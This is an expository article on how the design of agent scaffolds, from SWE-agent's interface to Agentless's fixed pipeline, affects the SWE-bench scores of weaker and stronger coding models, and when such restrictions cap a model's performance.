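# How Rigid Agent Scaffolds Can Hold Back Stronger Language Models

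## What an agent scaffold does and why early ones were elaborate

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot by itself open a file, run a program or keep a record of what it did ten minutes ago. An agent scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that supplies those abilities: it puts together the text that the model receives, carries out the actions that the model writes, and stores the history of the run. Model and scaffold together make up a language-model agent. Much of the literature of 2026 calls this software a "harness", and Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, a source-code study of eleven coding agents, treat the two words as near-synonyms. (An *evaluation* harness is something else. It wraps a whole agent in order to run it against test tasks.)

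Engineers designed many scaffolds to work around specific mistakes made by the models they had in 2023 and 2024. If a later model no longer makes those mistakes, the workarounds may do more harm than good.

### The loop

A run starts with a prompt containing standing instructions, a description of the available actions and the task. The model replies, usually with a few sentences of reasoning and then an action, such as a command for the computer's shell (a text interface for giving the operating system instructions). The scaffold extracts the action from the reply, executes it and collects the output, which researchers call the observation. It then adds the reply and the observation to the history and sends the full history back to the model for the next action. This repeats until the model issues a finishing command or the run reaches a limit on steps or money.

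This cycle of thought, action and observation is called ReAct. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open coding scaffolds and found that seven use ReAct as their main control structure.

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so anything the scaffold leaves out of the history is lost unless the model fetches it again. Leaving everything in makes the input grow with each call, because every call then includes the output of all the calls before it. Rombaut, following earlier measurements, calls this growth a "token snowball effect" (a token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which models process text).

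The designer chooses how much of this the scaffold's code decides and how much it leaves to the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026) divides a scaffold's work into six responsibilities: observation, context, control, action, state, and verification. Each can be tiny or huge. At one end, mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of code around a single shell tool. Other designs offer the model dozens of special actions or, like Agentless, replace the open loop with a fixed pipeline.

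### One task, from issue to hidden tests

SWE-bench is the standard test for coding agents. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept those that the projects had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that came with tests. After checking that everything installed and ran, they had 2,294 tasks. For each task, the model gets the text of the issue and a copy of the codebase from before the fix, and must produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to change.

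Evaluation software then applies the patch and adds the tests that came with the developers' repair, which are hidden from the model during the run. It runs these with the older tests in the same files, which were in the codebase the model received. In each task, at least one test failed before the developers' repair and passed after it. A median of 51 further tests per task check that the patch did not break anything that worked before. A task is resolved only if all these tests, of both kinds, pass, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved.

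*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) includes a complete run on one such task, using OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. A user had reported a bug in `requests`, a Python library for communicating with web servers. The library converted the method name `b'GET'`, stored as bytes, into the literal text `"b'GET'"`, including the prefix and quotation marks. Servers did not recognize that method and returned "404 Not Found".

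The run took ten actions. The model first searched for `sessions.py`, the file mentioned in the issue, and found two copies. It opened the one that did not look like a build by-product. The scaffold displayed only the first 100 of the file's 671 lines, which did not include the faulty call, so the model searched the file for the function's name, got two line numbers and jumped to line 428. Its fifth action replaced that line with four new ones that decode a bytes value into normal text before the old conversion runs. Then it created a small script, filled it with a request that used a bytes method, ran it, and got status 200, which means success. It deleted the script and submitted. The patch passed the hidden tests, although the developers had fixed the bug differently, by calling a helper function already in the library.

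In this run, the prompt advised the model to start by reproducing the bug, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote its test script only after the repair. The scaffold had many parts, but it wasn't rigid, because its code let the model ignore that advice. A rigid scaffold could have forced the order by withholding the edit command until a reproduction script existed.

Several other tests followed the original. SWE-bench Lite is a selection of 300 fairly self-contained bug repairs that is cheaper to run. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 in response to complaints about the original. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) summarises the complaints that some tests were too specific, some issue descriptions too vague, and some environments too hard to set up. Verified measures the same skill as the original with 500 tasks. According to the SWE-bench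 website, human annotators reviewed each task for a clear description, correct tests and enough information to solve it. Rombaut briefly describes SWE-bench Pro as adding harder tasks that span several files and resisting contamination, the leaking of answers into a model's training data. Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks instead of repository repairs.

### What the models of 2023 and 2024 got wrong

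For the first SWE-bench results, a keyword search selected files from the codebase, and the model had to write its patch in a single reply, without an agent loop. Anthropic's Claude 2, the best model in the original comparison, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

One obstacle was the size of the codebases, which average 438,000 lines in SWE-bench. ChatGPT-3.5 could take in about 16,000 tokens, GPT-4 about 33,000 and Claude 2 about 100,000. When Jimenez and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved text from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens, the search found an average of 51% of the files that needed changing, up from 30%, but Claude 2's resolve rate fell from 1.96% to 1.22%. When they gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the developers had edited, it resolved 4.8% of tasks. When they cut those files down to the edited lines and 15 lines on either side, it resolved 5.9%. Some of that gain must come from the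 excerpts showing where the bug is. Still, both results favored shorter inputs, and scaffold builders understandably concluded that models should get less text at a time.

The models also often got the patch format wrong. Only 43% of Claude 2's patches and 27% of GPT-4 Turbo's could be applied to the code. The rest failed before any tests ran.

Putting the model in a loop with a shell revealed further problems. Yang and colleagues describe GPT-4 Turbo printing whole files into its own context, getting indentation wrong, and struggling with `sed`, an editing command that prints nothing when it succeeds. Even with their improved interface, 51.7% of runs on the full benchmark contained at least one edit that failed a syntax check. An attempt at editing had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but that chance fell to 57.2% after one failure. The researchers had another model classify the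 unresolved runs on SWE-bench Lite by cause, and it attributed 23.4% of them to edit loops from which the agent never recovered.

There is less evidence for another weakness people often add to this list, that early agents lost sight of their goal. Yang and colleagues noticed that runs that had not succeeded by about the twentieth turn tended to continue with small local edits instead of looking elsewhere. They suggest "overwhelming context or greedy tendencies" as the cause, but did not test this. An agent that keeps editing the wrong function may have lost track of the issue, or may just have failed to find a better approach.

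### The SWE-agent design

The Princeton group built SWE-agent to address these problems. It is the clearest historical case because the paper gives a reason for nearly every part of the design. Its central idea is the agent-computer interface, a set of commands and displays designed for a language model, much as a code editor is designed for a person.

The file viewer shows at most 100 numbered lines at a time, along with how many lines lie above and below. The model can scroll or jump to a line. If a search finds more than 50 results, the scaffold shows none of them and prompts the model for a narrower query. The edit command takes a first line, a last line and the replacement text, then displays the changed passage so the model doesn't need another step to view it. A program called a linter checks each edit for syntax errors, bad indentation and undefined names. If it finds one, the scaffold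 undoes the edit and shows the model the error, the passage as it would have looked, and the passage as it is. The designers tried leaving out parts of this message and found, for instance, that the model repeated the same command more often when it wasn't shown the failed edit.

The scaffold also trims the history. It keeps the last five observations whole and replaces each older one with a single line giving the number of lines omitted. The opening instructions and the model's own earlier thoughts and commands stay in place. Yang and colleagues wanted to save tokens and to remove outdated copies of files that the model had since changed. Short context windows were no longer the whole reason for trimming, since GPT-4 Turbo could take 128,000 tokens and Claude 3 Opus, the other model in the study, could take 200,000.

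The scaffold also requires each reply to contain one passage of discussion and one command, in a set layout. If a reply is malformed, the scaffold returns an error message and lets the model try again, but three malformed replies in a row end the run. The run also ends if it costs more than $4, and the scaffold then submits whatever edits exist. The prompt also has a worked example and several tips, including a reminder that a command that failed once will fail again unless the model changes it.

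Did the parts help? For GPT-4 Turbo they clearly did. On the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite it resolved 18.0% with the full design and 11.0% with a plain shell and a worked example (7.3% without the example). Yang and colleagues also altered one part at a time:

| Change to SWE-agent | Resolve rate with GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|
| None (full design) | 18.0% |
| No worked example | 16.3% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
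| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| Full history instead of the last five observations | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search results one at a time | 12.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |

Six runs of the full design scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, so the larger gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, though the altered versions have no repeat runs. The row on one-at-a-time search shows that part of a scaffold could already hold a model back in 2024. That tool copied the way a person steps through matches in a text editor, and the model did worse with it than with no search tool because it stepped through every match until its budget or context ran out.

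These results do not establish that the design suits models in general. Yang and colleagues treated the model as fixed and designed the interface to suit it. They read through failed runs, wrote tips to prevent the errors they found, and tried combinations of settings on a small development set. They call the result portable because Claude 3 Opus resolved 10.5% of the full benchmark with it, but they report no plain-shell run for Opus, so the paper does not show how much the interface contributed to that score. Their trials of settings also give some reason for caution. A 200-line window with the full history and slightly more randomness in the model's output was the worst of eight combinations for GPT-4 Turbo (8.7%, against 15.1% for the best) but tied for best for Claude 3 Opus (8.1%). The trials used only 37 tasks, too few to support firm conclusions.

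The designers acknowledged that guardrails could also get in the model's way. Suppose the model wants to remove an argument from a function. If it deletes the argument from the function's first line while the body still uses it, the linter reports an undefined name and the scaffold rejects the edit. The model has to remove the uses first or make all the changes in one edit, and in the paper's example the 100-line window was too small to show the whole function. The guardrail therefore blocked a sensible order of work. Yang and colleagues write that whether to add such a guardrail depends on how many common errors it prevents and how much it interferes with the model's usual way of working. Both depend on the model, and the guardrail prevents fewer errors as models stop making them.

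The parts of SWE-agent fall into five groups, based on which of the model's decisions they take over or try to steer. In two of these groups, SWE-agent was fairly loose. It only recommended an order of steps, and the model could still use ordinary shell commands as well as the special ones.

| Weakness | Part built for it | Kind of restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting from the goal in long runs | Tips on the order of work: reproduce the bug, repair it, run the script again | Step order |
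| Malformed replies and commands | One discussion and one command per turn, in a set layout | Action format |
| Clumsy reading, searching and editing in the shell | 100-line viewer, capped search, line-range edit command | Tool menu |
| Short context windows, distraction by old output | One-line placeholders for all but the last five observations | History |
| Repeated failing edits, long fruitless runs | Syntax check that undoes bad edits, end after three malformed replies, $4 budget | Retries and limits |

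## What it means for a scaffold to cap a model

To find out whether a guardrail still helps a newer model, a tester needs two scores. Let V(M,S) be the score of model M in scaffold S, for example its resolve rate. Let S0 be the same scaffold with one restriction removed and everything else left alone. The restriction caps M if

V(M,S) < V(M,S0)

by more than repeated runs of the same setup vary.

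That condition concerns a single model, and the one-at-a-time search tool that lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score in 2024 met it. The claim about old scaffolds and new models also requires the difference V(M,S) − V(M,S0) to change from positive for a weaker model to negative for a stronger one. The stronger model may still beat the weaker one inside S, but it scores lower there than it would in S0.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar notation and divides the variation in scores into the effect of the model, the effect of the scaffold and an interaction between them. If a scaffold component's effect changes sign from one model to another, there is always an interaction. But an interaction can also occur without a change of sign. A component that adds 15 points to a weak model's score and nothing to a strong model's produces a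 large interaction without capping either model.

S0 can be harder to build than to define. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) comes close to the ideal design. It runs the same program, either Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, with three sets of tools: the defaults, a shell without file-editing tools, and a single tool for executing code. Experimenters can switch off the unwanted tools in Claude Code, but they can't switch off the patching tool in Codex. The study instead uses the prompt to ask the model not to use that tool, and the model may ignore the request.

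### An invented example

Suppose a pipeline makes one pass through each task. A locating stage picks one file and sends it to a repair stage, which receives nothing else. The locating stage picks the right file in 78% of tasks, and no task can be solved from the wrong file. If the repair stage solves a share r of the tasks where it has the right file, the pipeline's score is 0.78 × r.

A weak model with r = 50% scores 39%, a strong one with r = 90% scores 70.2%, and a perfect one scores 78%. Without the boundary, the model can open any file at any time. The weak model then gets lost more often and falls to 33%, while the strong model finds most of the files that the locating stage missed and reaches 84%. The pipeline therefore raises the weak model's score by 6 points and lowers the strong model's by 13.8.

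Some changes to the pipeline lift the 78% limit and others leave it where it is:

| Change (all numbers invented) | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| Better model in the repair stage only | 78% |
| Ten candidate patches instead of one | 78% |
| A test run that discards bad patches | 78% |
| One return to the locating stage, which finds half of the missed files | 89% |
| Three files passed on, with the right one among them 90% of the time | 90% |
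| Better model in the locating stage too, right 92% of the time | 92% |
| Repair stage free to open any file | No limit from locating |

So a better model can lift the limit by itself if it also locates the relevant files. It can't if a keyword search chooses them, as in the first SWE-bench experiments, or if the builder keeps an older, cheaper model for that stage. If the locating stage shows the model only file names, a better model helps partly, because it will guess better from the names, but they give no clue to where some bugs are.

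### Changes of sign in real experiments

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match on SWE-bench Verified. It tests two versions of one scaffold, one with eight tools for reading, searching and editing files, fetching web pages and running shell commands, and the other with only the shell for the same work. The number after each model's name below is its size in billions of parameters.

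| Model | Eight tools | Shell only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | +15.0 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | +1.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | −3.6 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 128B | 68.6% | 45.4% | +23.2 |

Within the Nemotron family, the effect of the larger tool menu changes sign with model size, as the claim predicts. But the eight tools include the shell, so the larger menu took no action away from the 550B model. Fan and colleagues suggest that it added overhead instead. The 3.6-point loss is also small, though it was statistically significant in their test. On this benchmark, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites ten reruns of one unchanged setup in which scores varied by as much as 6 points.

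Mistral's result is harder to fit with the claim. Its model had the best score of the four with the full menu and lost the most without it. About a third of its shell-only runs ended before it had edited a file. In this claim, a "stronger" model therefore has to mean one that is better at the work the scaffold part does for it, which overall score measures poorly.

A much larger loss appears in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), which tested two sizes of a model called SWE-agent-LM on writing methods for Django, a Python web framework. Compared with no scaffold, a scaffold limited to ten steps raised the 7B version's score from 5.85 to 24.51 but cut the 32B version's from 66.57 to 39.62. With 75 steps, the 32B version scored 63.51, so the ten-step limit lowered its score by about 24 points, a clear case of capping. The 7B version's gain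 doesn't show that the short limit itself helped, because the gain is measured against no scaffold rather than a longer limit.

The same pattern can appear in prompts, without any agent. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, gave OpenAI models school mathematics problems along with strict rules, such as using only the numbers and relationships in the problem. The rules stopped GPT-4o from making plausible but wrong assumptions, and it solved 97 of 100 problems, against 93 with a plain request to think step by step. GPT-5 did worse with the rules, scoring 94.00% against 96.36% on 1,317 problems, which Khan attributes to the model reading the questions too literally. GPT-4o's gain from the rules was just four problems, though, and Khan ran each problem once.

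### Results that look like capping

Often a scaffold component simply stops helping with a stronger model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit. The engineers added context resets, which start a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had the problem, so the resets became "dead weight". That is a reason to remove them, but nothing in the account indicates that they lowered Opus 4.5's scores. Similarly, the planning tool in Fan and colleagues' scaffold added 11.6 points on SWE-bench Verified for the 30B Nemotron, while the three larger models scored between 0.4 and 2.6 points lower with it, differences too small to be significant.

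A scaffold can also waste tokens without capping the model, and the two are easy to confuse. Liu and Han ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds and found mostly similar scores, though costs could differ widely. The most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for another. Extra tokens lower a score only if they make the run hit a limit that ends it. SWE-agent's $4 budget could be such a limit, so a wasteful component that is harmless in one test might cap the model in another.

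Some apparent caps come from faults in the adapter, the code that passes tasks from a benchmark to the scaffold and returns the results. Liu and Han point to a comparison in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. A reader who saw only the lower score could wrongly blame the scaffold's design.

A model may also fail in a format because it was never trained on it. In the shell-only version, the 30B Nemotron kept calling file tools that didn't exist, and 66% of its Terminal-Bench runs ended with such calls. This complicates the comparison for weaker models as much as for stronger ones, since some of the benefit of the larger set of tools came from their familiar names.

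A benchmark's own ceiling can hide a scaffold's effect or be mistaken for one. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored between 95.6% and 97.7% in three scaffolds, and neither varied by more than 1.7 points. A weaker model, Inkling, varied by 7.5. Scores near 97% leave hardly any room for a difference to show, so these results don't establish that strong models are insensitive to the choice of scaffold. If several generations of models all stall at the same score in S, the scaffold may seem to be the cause, and only a run in S0 can rule it out. If they stall there too, the limit lies in the benchmark.

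### Rigid and elaborate are different properties

Barbaste and colleagues count 43 tools in Claude Code, and mini-SWE-agent has one, but in both the model decides what to do next. Agentless gives the model fewer decisions than either, because its code sends every task through the same stages. Martin (2025), an engineer who builds research agents, makes the same distinction between workflows, which put model calls inside predefined code paths, and agents, which call tools in a loop.

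The number of parts in a scaffold is a poor guide to how well a model scores with it. Guo and colleagues list 76.8% for Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% in OpenHands, a far larger system. If complexity alone held strong models back, OpenHands should have scored clearly lower.

Small scaffolds can be restrictive too. Mini-SWE-agent never trims its history, so a run stops when the history outgrows the model's context window. Fan and colleagues tested the effect of this kind of limit with a 32,000-token window. The 550B Nemotron resolved 6.4% of SWE-bench Verified without trimming and 58.4% when the scaffold summarised older material. The same addition raised the 30B model's score from 9.4% to 23.8%, so the simpler scaffold held back the stronger model more.

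### The argument in four premises

The case that a part built for weak models will cap strong ones runs as follows.

1. The part removes options or information from the model.
2. Their removal helped a weaker model.
3. A stronger model would have made good use of them.
4. The stronger model cannot get round the restriction.

If all four hold, the part should lower the stronger model's score. Each can fail, and they fail for different reasons.

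Browser Use, a company that makes software for web-browsing agents, argues that agent frameworks fail because "their action spaces are incomplete", which is a strong version of the idea behind premise 1. But many scaffold parts don't remove any of the model's options. SWE-agent's file viewer and editor were available alongside an ordinary shell, as were the seven extra tools in Fan and colleagues' experiment. Such parts can still hurt performance by lengthening the prompt or giving the model more ways to choose badly, but this harm comes from clutter and can occur even in a scaffold that restricts nothing.

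For premise 2, there is good evidence that heavy structure can help a weak model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds for weaker ones on four tests of reasoning about what other people believe and want. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91. Most of the gain came from moving reasoning into fixed code, sorting questions by type and enforcing strict answer formats. Gemini-3.5-flash, which was already stronger, gained less.

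The fact that a scaffold has helped its users is only weak evidence that any particular part of it helped. An engineer at Anthropic who tried to simplify a three-agent coding scaffold found it hard to tell which pieces were having an effect. A part that never helped may well hurt a strong model, but it was already a bad idea before models improved.

Premise 3 is probably the weakest, because giving a model back what the scaffold took away doesn't mean that the model will use it. Fan and colleagues tested this almost directly. One version of their scaffold replaced old command outputs with short placeholders and discarded the originals. Another kept the originals and gave the model a tool to retrieve them. The tool made no useful difference, and the average score across 32 comparisons was 0.36 points lower with it. In more than half of the settings that had the tool, no model called it. Perhaps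 the old outputs no longer mattered, or the models found it easier to run a command again, but in either case the discarded information wasn't what held them back.

Zhang and colleagues object more generally to the same premise. They argue that a better model makes fewer errors but cannot supply feedback that the scaffold fails to provide, so some parts of the scaffold stay necessary however good models become. This seems right when the scaffold hides errors, since a model that never sees the result of a failed test cannot react to it. It is less convincing when the model has a shell and can run the test and read the output itself. Their argument relies largely on defining error recovery as a property of the scaffold, a definition that is harder to apply when the model checks its own work.

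A shell is also the main problem for premise 4. With a shell, a model can print a whole file despite a 100-line viewer, or write its own search script. Mistral's model sent 71.9% of its working actions on Terminal-Bench through the shell even when it had all the other tools, so a model like that can ignore a clumsy special editor.

The model can't work around other restrictions. It can't read history that the scaffold has deleted and stored nowhere, return to an earlier stage of a one-way pipeline, or take an eleventh step when the limit is ten. A tool menu without a shell is an equally firm limit, sometimes by design. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) contrasts a shell, which can run any code, with a curated catalogue that contains only the functions an organisation has authorised. A company may accept a lower score in exchange for an agent that can't delete its customer database. The catalogue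 still caps the model in the sense defined here, even though the company has good reason to keep it.

### The Bitter Lesson and the reply to it

The general argument is older than language-model agents. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) found the same pattern across 70 years of AI research, in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a system, which helps at first but later "plateaus and even inhibits further progress". A general method that uses far more computation then overtakes it. Sutton's explanation is that computing power keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it eventually beats one that depends on human insight.

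In *Stanford CS25*, a 2024 lecture on model architectures, the OpenAI researcher Chung illustrated this with two curves of performance against computing power. The method with more built-in structure starts higher but flattens out, while the one with less structure starts lower, keeps rising and overtakes it. The same picture fits scaffolds well if model ability replaces computing power, and the curves then cross where V(M,S) − V(M,S0) changes sign.

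Martin applied Chung's idea to his own program. In late 2024 he released a web-research system in which one model call divided a request into report sections, and several workers then researched and wrote the sections in parallel. He avoided tool calling because models were unreliable at it. Models improved at tool calling within months, but his system couldn't use the new tools, and it split every request into sections whether or not that suited the question. The reports were often disjointed. He rebuilt the system as a group of agents that could plan their own research, but each agent still wrote its own section. The reports stayed disjointed until he moved all the writing to a single final step.

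This case is helpful because Martin didn't notice that the restriction had survived the first rewrite. It doesn't measure capping, though, because he reports a research benchmark score for the final version (43.5) but not for the original workflow with the same model.

Sutton's essay gives a reason to expect that scaffolds can cap models, but it doesn't test the claim. Its historical cases compare rival research programmes over decades, whereas testing for a cap means comparing one model in two nearly identical scaffolds. Sutton also favours learning and search rather than small programs as such, and a scaffold that generates many patches and tests each one is doing a kind of search.

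The best argument against "remove the structure" comes from Chung's own lecture. He says researchers obviously should not always choose the least structured method, because it may not work yet with the computing power they have. They should use the amount of structure that works best now, and the mistake is to leave it in place afterwards. He adds that researchers have an incentive to add structure, since they can publish a paper about a new component but seldom about removing one.

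The agents of 2023 illustrate the problem of giving a model too little structure too early. In *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, McAteer (2026) recalls AutoGPT, which let a model run on its own in a loop. He calculates that a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task without an error only about 36% of the time. With such a model, it was worth having a person approve each step or fixing the order of work. McAteer thinks this changed around the end of 2024, when models had become more capable than the tools around them allowed for.

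Anthropic's engineer had a more mixed experience with later models. A first attempt to radically simplify the three-agent scaffold made the results worse, and the engineer then removed one component at a time. With Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer could drop the division of work into short sprints but kept the planner, because without it the model built applications with fewer features. A separate agent that tested the finished application was no longer needed for easier jobs but still caught problems in the hardest parts of the build.

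## Fixed pipelines and imposed plans

The best-documented fixed pipeline in software repair is Agentless, built at the University of Illinois. In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked whether repair needed an autonomous agent at all, because the models of the time often misused tools and explored badly when they had many actions to choose from. The models were also poor at recognising misleading information, so one wrong step could spoil the 30 or 40 that followed.

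### Agentless, stage by stage

Agentless starts by printing the codebase as a tree of folder and file names and asking the model which files probably need editing. Names alone can mislead, so it also searches the code. It splits the files into chunks and turns each chunk, and the issue, into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. It then picks the files whose chunks have embeddings closest to the issue's, leaving out folders the model has already judged irrelevant. Finally, it combines the two lists of files and keeps three.

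Agentless shows the model a skeleton of those three files, with class and function headers and some comments but no function bodies. The model picks the classes and functions worth a closer look, and only then gets their full code and marks the places to edit. Agentless runs this last step four times, with some randomness in the output, and keeps the four answers separate.

For each answer, the repair stage extracts the marked code plus ten lines on either side and prompts the model for ten patches, for a total of 40 candidates across all answers. Each patch contains the old passage and its replacement, so the model writes only a short edit.

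The last stage has to choose one of the 40 patches without the hidden tests. Agentless runs the project's existing tests on the unrepaired code and keeps the ones that pass, and the model removes any that a correct repair might have to break. The model also writes 40 versions of a new test meant to reproduce the bug. Agentless runs these on the unrepaired code, discards those that don't show the bug, and keeps the version that appears most often. It then selects the patches that break the fewest existing tests and, among those, the ones that pass the new test. If none pass, it ignores the new test. Finally, it groups patches that differ only in details such as spacing and comments, and submits one from the largest group.

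In SWE-agent's run on the `requests` bug, GPT-4 Turbo opened a file, found that the first 100 lines didn't include the faulty call, and searched again. Agentless doesn't let the model search again, so if the pipeline selects the wrong three files, the model can't open a fourth. When the model is looking at a file's skeleton, it can't open a function to check a guess before naming it. It also can't run code while it is still working out the cause.

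The validation stage runs code only to choose among existing patches. Error messages don't go back to the model, so it can't use them to fix a nearly correct patch. *PatchPilot* (2025), which presents another repair system, calls this approach "human-based planning" and points out that Agentless can't revise its diagnosis, patches or tests when the candidates fail. Guo and colleagues similarly object that workflows in general improve the input to each step but include no mechanism for noticing a mistake and recovering from it.

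### Where the tasks drop out

Xia and colleagues measured how often the right code survived each stage with GPT-4o on SWE-bench Lite. Converted into numbers of tasks, their results look like this:

| Point in the pipeline | Tasks, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Chosen files include the ones the developers edited | 245 |
| Chosen classes and functions include the right ones | 175 |
| The four sets of edit locations, taken together, include the right ones | 169 |
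| At least one candidate patch resolves the task | 126 |
| The submitted patch resolves the task | 96 |

The upper three rows count only the places that the developers edited. A patch somewhere else can also pass the hidden tests, so these numbers aren't hard limits like the 78% in the invented example. They do suggest that the pipeline loses the most tasks when it chooses files (55) and when it chooses functions from their headers (another 70). Using a better model only in the repair stage would recover few of those tasks.

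With GPT-4o, showing the model whole files instead of skeletons kept the right functions in 53.7% of tasks, down from 58.3%, and the step cost about seven times as much. Skipping the skeleton stage and going straight from files to edit locations also did worse, at 47.0% against 50.7%. Merging the four sets of edit locations into one longer excerpt captured the right place more often than any single set did, but Agentless then resolved 85 tasks rather than 96.

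Xia and colleagues think long inputs confused the model. If so, hiding code from GPT-4o helped it, which is premise 2 of the argument for capping. The three files together average 3,400 lines, and a later model that can read that much without trouble might well do better with the whole files. The paper's experiments can't show whether it would, because they use only GPT-4o.

The design also kept mistakes from spreading. SWE-agent could fall into loops in which one failed edit led to the next. This can't happen in Agentless, where a bad patch is only one of 40 candidates. Even unreliable tests were useful. Agentless produced a reproduction test for 213 tasks, but the developers' own fix passed only 94 of those tests. Agentless resolved 77 tasks when it simply chose the most common patch. Adding the existing tests raised that to 81, and adding the reproduction tests raised it to 96.

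On a cleaned-up set of 249 SWE-bench Lite tasks, Agentless, with its fixed order of steps, performed about as well as leading commercial agents when the issue named the bug's location or contained useful keywords, but worse than them when the issue did neither. Xia and colleagues attribute the agents' advantage to their search tools. However, several of those agents used other models or undisclosed ones, so the scaffold may not be the whole reason.

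### The same model in a pipeline and in a loop

GPT-4o did clearly better in Agentless's pipeline than in SWE-agent's loop, resolving 38.8% of SWE-bench Verified compared with 23.2%. On Lite it resolved 32.0% with Agentless and 18.3% with SWE-agent, and Agentless cost $0.70 per task compared with $2.53. The comparison isn't quite even, because Agentless selects from 40 patches while SWE-agent submits one. But with only four candidates per task, Agentless resolved 80 Lite tasks, or 26.7%.

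AutoCodeRover-v2, in which the model searches the code step by step to find the bug, came much closer, reaching 38.4% on Verified with GPT-4o. Xia and colleagues classify it as an agent, but Fan and colleagues group AutoCodeRover with Agentless as a constrained pipeline. Its score is therefore better evidence for a mixed design than for a free loop.

OpenAI adopted Agentless as its standard way of reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. Its 2025 *o3 mini system card* compares Agentless with an internal scaffold that has tools for repeatedly editing and debugging files. o3-mini, a newer model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 39% in Agentless and 61% in the internal scaffold. This 22-point difference is far larger than the 6 points by which reruns of one unchanged setup have varied on this benchmark.

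The two scores are not exactly comparable. The run with tools used a slightly different version of the model from the one OpenAI planned to release, and OpenAI averaged the scores differently. The tool score is an average over four attempts per task, while the Agentless score averages up to five patches and leaves out empty ones, unless all five are empty. Leaving out empty patches can only raise the Agentless score, so it doesn't explain the gap.

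Another difference has the opposite effect, because OpenAI seems to have averaged over individual patches instead of scoring the one the pipeline would have selected. If so, Agentless got no credit for its last stage, which had helped GPT-4o considerably. Both settings used the same 477 tasks, so the 23 missing ones don't favor either setting.

A later OpenAI chart lists o3-mini at 49.3% on SWE-bench Verified without naming the scaffold. If that score also came from Agentless, with different settings, the advantage of the tools would shrink to about 12 points. That gap would still be large, but 39% may not be the highest score o3-mini could get in a pipeline.

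The choice of scaffold also affects how models compare. With Agentless, o1 scored 48%, 9 points above o3-mini. The card gives no score for o1 with the internal tools, but o1 may have gained as much from them as o3-mini did, or more.

The pipeline beats the loop by 15.6 points with GPT-4o and loses by 22 with the newer o3-mini. This reversal fits the claim, but the two comparisons used different loops. GPT-4o ran in SWE-agent, and o3-mini ran in a scaffold that OpenAI built. GPT-4o might also have done well with OpenAI's tools, and o3-mini might have done badly in SWE-agent. Agentless and OpenAI's scaffold also differ in much more than the order of steps, so we can't attribute all 22 points to the fixed order. The card supports the narrower conclusion that results from Agentless understated what o3-mini could do.

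A loop didn't always help o3-mini, either. Another test in the same card asked models to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI's employees. o3-mini worked in a loop with command-line tools and scored 0%. OpenAI suspects that the model followed instructions poorly and was confused about the format for calling tools.

Pipelines can also keep improving as the models inside them improve. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) trained a model for an Agentless-style workflow and reached 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified, the best result for an open model at the time and close to o3-mini's score with tools. The result isn't directly comparable with those of GPT-4o or o3-mini, because the model was trained for the workflow and the workflow itself had changed, including a better procedure for writing tests. Still, the score shows that a fixed order of stages doesn't by itself limit a model to about 40%.

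Researchers still use pipelines partly because they make training simpler. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) simplifies the three-step search for the right code so that the model can use more of its reasoning on the repair. Reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding good outputs, can then focus on writing patches. A developer who wants that focus may choose a pipeline even if the finished model would score higher in a loop.

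### A plan that the model keeps

Many scaffolds impose planning in a much weaker way. They have the model write a list of steps, show it the list during the run and let it change the list at any time. With such a planning tool, the model can replace "repair" with "search again" or ignore the list, whereas the code in Agentless moves on to repair whether or not the model has found the bug. A planning tool therefore isn't rigid by the definition used here, although it can still waste tokens or nudge a model into a poor routine.

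Fan and colleagues provide the best controlled evidence on such a tool. They wrote a small scaffold from scratch so that they could switch parts of it on and off. Every version runs the same ReAct loop, in which the model chooses each action. They varied three components: planning, the tool menu and the handling of history. The rest stayed in place, including access controls for files, automatic checks on edited Python code, and a monitor that ends a run if the model keeps repeating a failing action.

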